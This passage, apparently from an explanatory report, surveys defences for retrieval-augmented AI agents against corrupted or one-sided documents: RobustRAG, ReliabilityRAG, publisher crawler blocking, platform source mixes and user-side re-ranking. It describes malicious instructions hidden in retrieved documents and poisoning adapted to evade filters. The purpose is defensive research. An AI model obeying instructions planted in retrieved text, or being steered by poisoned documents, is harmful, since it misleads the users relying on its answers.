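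Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to up to 71% of the multiple-choice questions and up to 38% of the short-answer ones, whatever the attacker wrote in the corrupted passage. The guarantee weakens as the attacker corrupts more passages. It disappears when half are corrupted, because nobody could work out the right answer from the passages alone unless useful ones outnumbered malicious ones. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

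A later method, from Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, looks for contradictions instead of counting votes:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
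4. The model answers again, using only that set.

With ten documents, this takes 11 calls to the main model and 45 comparisons. Many of these can run in parallel, so the typical delay for Mistral 7B rose only from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. A stance quota takes less computation but has no comparable guarantee.

ReliabilityRAG guarantees that a corrupted document's chance of surviving shrinks rapidly as the list gets longer, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors. With a perfect checker, the method can withstand corruption of any share below half the list. When Shen and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the last of ten documents, Llama 3.2-3B answered 13% of one set of questions correctly without the defence and 68% with it.

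This approach is poorly suited to true but one-sided documents. None of them is corrupted, so a limit on the number of corrupted documents has no clear meaning. Suppose ReliabilityRAG ran on the ten documents about office work. Five of the separate answers would favour a full return to the office and three would oppose it. If the two neutral answers contradicted neither side, the largest consistent set would contain the five supporting documents and the two neutral ones.

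The method would therefore discard all three opposing documents, raising the supporting share from 50% to 71%. Because it treats disagreement as a sign of attack, it can make a disputed question look settled. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority and would favour the view with the highest-ranked documents when several views are valid. They suggest that a future version could detect several large consistent sets and summarise each one. This would be similar to a stance quota but would not need stance labels.

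Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that robust aggregation also assumes each good document can answer the question by itself. That is reasonable for a question about the height of a mountain, but a decision about office work might require combining one document about staff turnover, another about rent and a third about output.

### Opponents who adapt

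People who want an agent to read their documents will adapt them to whatever rule the ranker uses. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) notes that poisoning can weaken many existing defences when it is adapted to them. Its method demotes passages whose match with the query is unstable under small random changes, which can be a sign that someone has tuned the text to the retriever. An ordinary article that argues one side may show no such sign. Shen and colleagues criticise another defence for assuming that malicious documents form a separate cluster, because attackers have a strong incentive to avoid forming one.

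They also tested a version of their defence for lists of 50 documents against an attack designed to evade it. When the planted document ranked first, it survived the filter in 72.4% of queries, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the adapted document was less persuasive. Attackers may often face this trade-off between evading the filter and being persuasive, but developers shouldn't count on it. A fair test of a stance quota would likewise use documents written by someone who knows how the quota works.

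### When the missing side is not in the pool

All of these defences need enough good documents to choose from, and a pool can lose them without anyone planning it. Many news publishers use a robots.txt file to tell AI companies' crawlers (the software that collects web pages) to stay away. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) followed 8,082 news and media websites from 2022 to 2025 and found that about 40% blocked at least one AI platform at some point.

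The sites that blocked AI systems were disproportionately large, factually reliable and politically centrist or left of centre. The pool left for ChatGPT and Perplexity therefore became less reliable and shifted to the right politically. Gemini's pool barely changed on either measure. When a site blocked Perplexity, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46 to 48%. Much of the displaced traffic went to large, reliable sites that were still available, but this did not make up for the change in the pool.

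Each publisher was presumably protecting its own work, and none had to intend the overall effect. A ranker calibrated to the remaining pool would reproduce that pool's political lean. Giving left and right equal shares would correct the imbalance in numbers, but the ranker would have fewer reliable documents to choose from on the side that lost more.

The problem is worse when one side is missing entirely. Suppose d6, d8 and d9, the three opposing documents about office work, never enter the pool. MMR returns d1, d3, d4, d5 and d7. The stance quota has no documents for its two opposing places, so it fills them with the best remaining ones and returns d1, d2, d3, d4 and d7. Calibration returns the same five. Each list has four supporting documents, one neutral and none opposing. Exposure fairness can't help, because it can only divide attention among the documents in the pool.

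A fixed target at least reveals the problem. The calibrated list's KL divergence is .02 when measured against the remaining pool, which looks nearly perfect, but 1.57 when measured against a target of 40% supporting, 40% opposing and 20% neutral. The software could respond to that gap by starting a new search or telling the agent that it found no opposing documents, instead of filling the places without comment.

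Alyukov and colleagues similarly propose that search engines attach a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to the language model. General warnings about slanted documents have mostly done little to help models. A warning about the specific gap might work better, since an agent would then know what to look for, but this needs testing.

### When the platform runs the ranker

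A platform can shape the pool, the ranking and the labels together. Zhou and colleagues show how much the choice of sources varies between platforms, using estimates of the visits that five AI platforms sent to news sites in 2025. Perplexity's visits were the most concentrated, as if they were split equally among about 21 sites. The equivalent number of sites is about 60 for Grok and 175 for ordinary search. On a political scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the average source scored −0.72 for Claude, −0.41 for Perplexity and −0.43 for ordinary search.

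Someone who relies on one platform gets that platform's mix of sources and can't easily see what another would have chosen. These figures are not evidence that any company tried to slant its results, and the AI platforms sent people to more factually reliable sources, on average, than ordinary search did. Visits also depend on what people ask and click, so they are only a rough guide to what the models read.

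The platform could run any of the four remedies, but it would also choose the target, and users would have to trust it. Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, argues that platforms tend to fix a bad recommender quickly when users leave, but may not do so otherwise. A re-ranker that protects users from the platform therefore has to run elsewhere, such as in the user's browser or the agent's software. Even there, a re-ranker that sorts items by the platform's categories or ratings remains partly under the platform's influence.

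### Searching beyond the list

One response to both omission and platform control is to consult an independent search engine, since different systems find different material. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit in which 37% of the websites that AI search systems cited were absent from traditional search results. A second engine is less useful against a flood, because a well-funded campaign can target several engines at once. Clock Tower X's contract, for example, includes monthly work on both search rankings and chatbots.

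The agent could also write a query for the opposing case, such as "evidence that office mandates increase staff turnover". This is more promising than rewording the original question because it targets different documents, although ordinary embedding models are poor at matching stance. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that rewording can stop weak attacks but often fails against stronger ones, partly because a good retriever matches text by meaning even when the wording changes.

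Such queries are riskier when the opposing side is wrong. The Pravda citations came from narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. An agent that searches for the case against a well-established fact is likely to ask that kind of question, and may find only sources published by the people who invented the case.

The remaining option is to re-rank on the user's side. Sato's AgentRecommender does this without the platform's help, and it also widens the pool. It starts from the ten related items that a shop or film site shows on a page. A language model (GPT-5.6 Luna in the experiments) reads the titles and picks the item most likely to lead to the kinds of items the list lacks. If the list is mostly action films, for example, the model might pick a horror film to find more horror. The software opens the chosen item's page and adds its ten recommendations to the pool. It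 repeats this process up to eight times, and the model then chooses ten items from everything collected.

Sato simulated three platforms from public datasets, with 100 users for each. For comparison, another method, iAgent, could only reorder the platform's original list.

| Goal for a list of ten | Platform's list | Reordered list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% of lists | 0% of lists | 68% of lists |
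| Five cheaper and five dearer home products | 16% of lists | 16% of lists | 64% of lists |
| Number of film genres | 5.51 | 5.51 | 8.94 |
| Number of music genres | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.34 |

Reordering changed none of the scores because the list still held the same ten items. All of the improvement came from looking at more pages, and even one extra page helped a lot.

On home products, more pages stopped helping once the success rate reached about 60%. Sato attributes this to the difficulty of guessing a product's price from its name. Guessing an article's stance from its headline could be at least as hard, though an agent could open the article to check.

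The experiments leave out two things that matter for an agent. Sato did not measure relevance, so some of the balanced lists may have included items the user had little reason to want. Sato also did not test whether the wider choice changed what anyone bought or decided.

The simulated platforms also took no countermeasures. A real one could limit how many pages the software opens, or link its items so that each page leads back to the same few products. Sato suggests saving the recommendations that users see during ordinary browsing. This would avoid the extra page requests, but the collection would contain only what the platform had already chosen to show.
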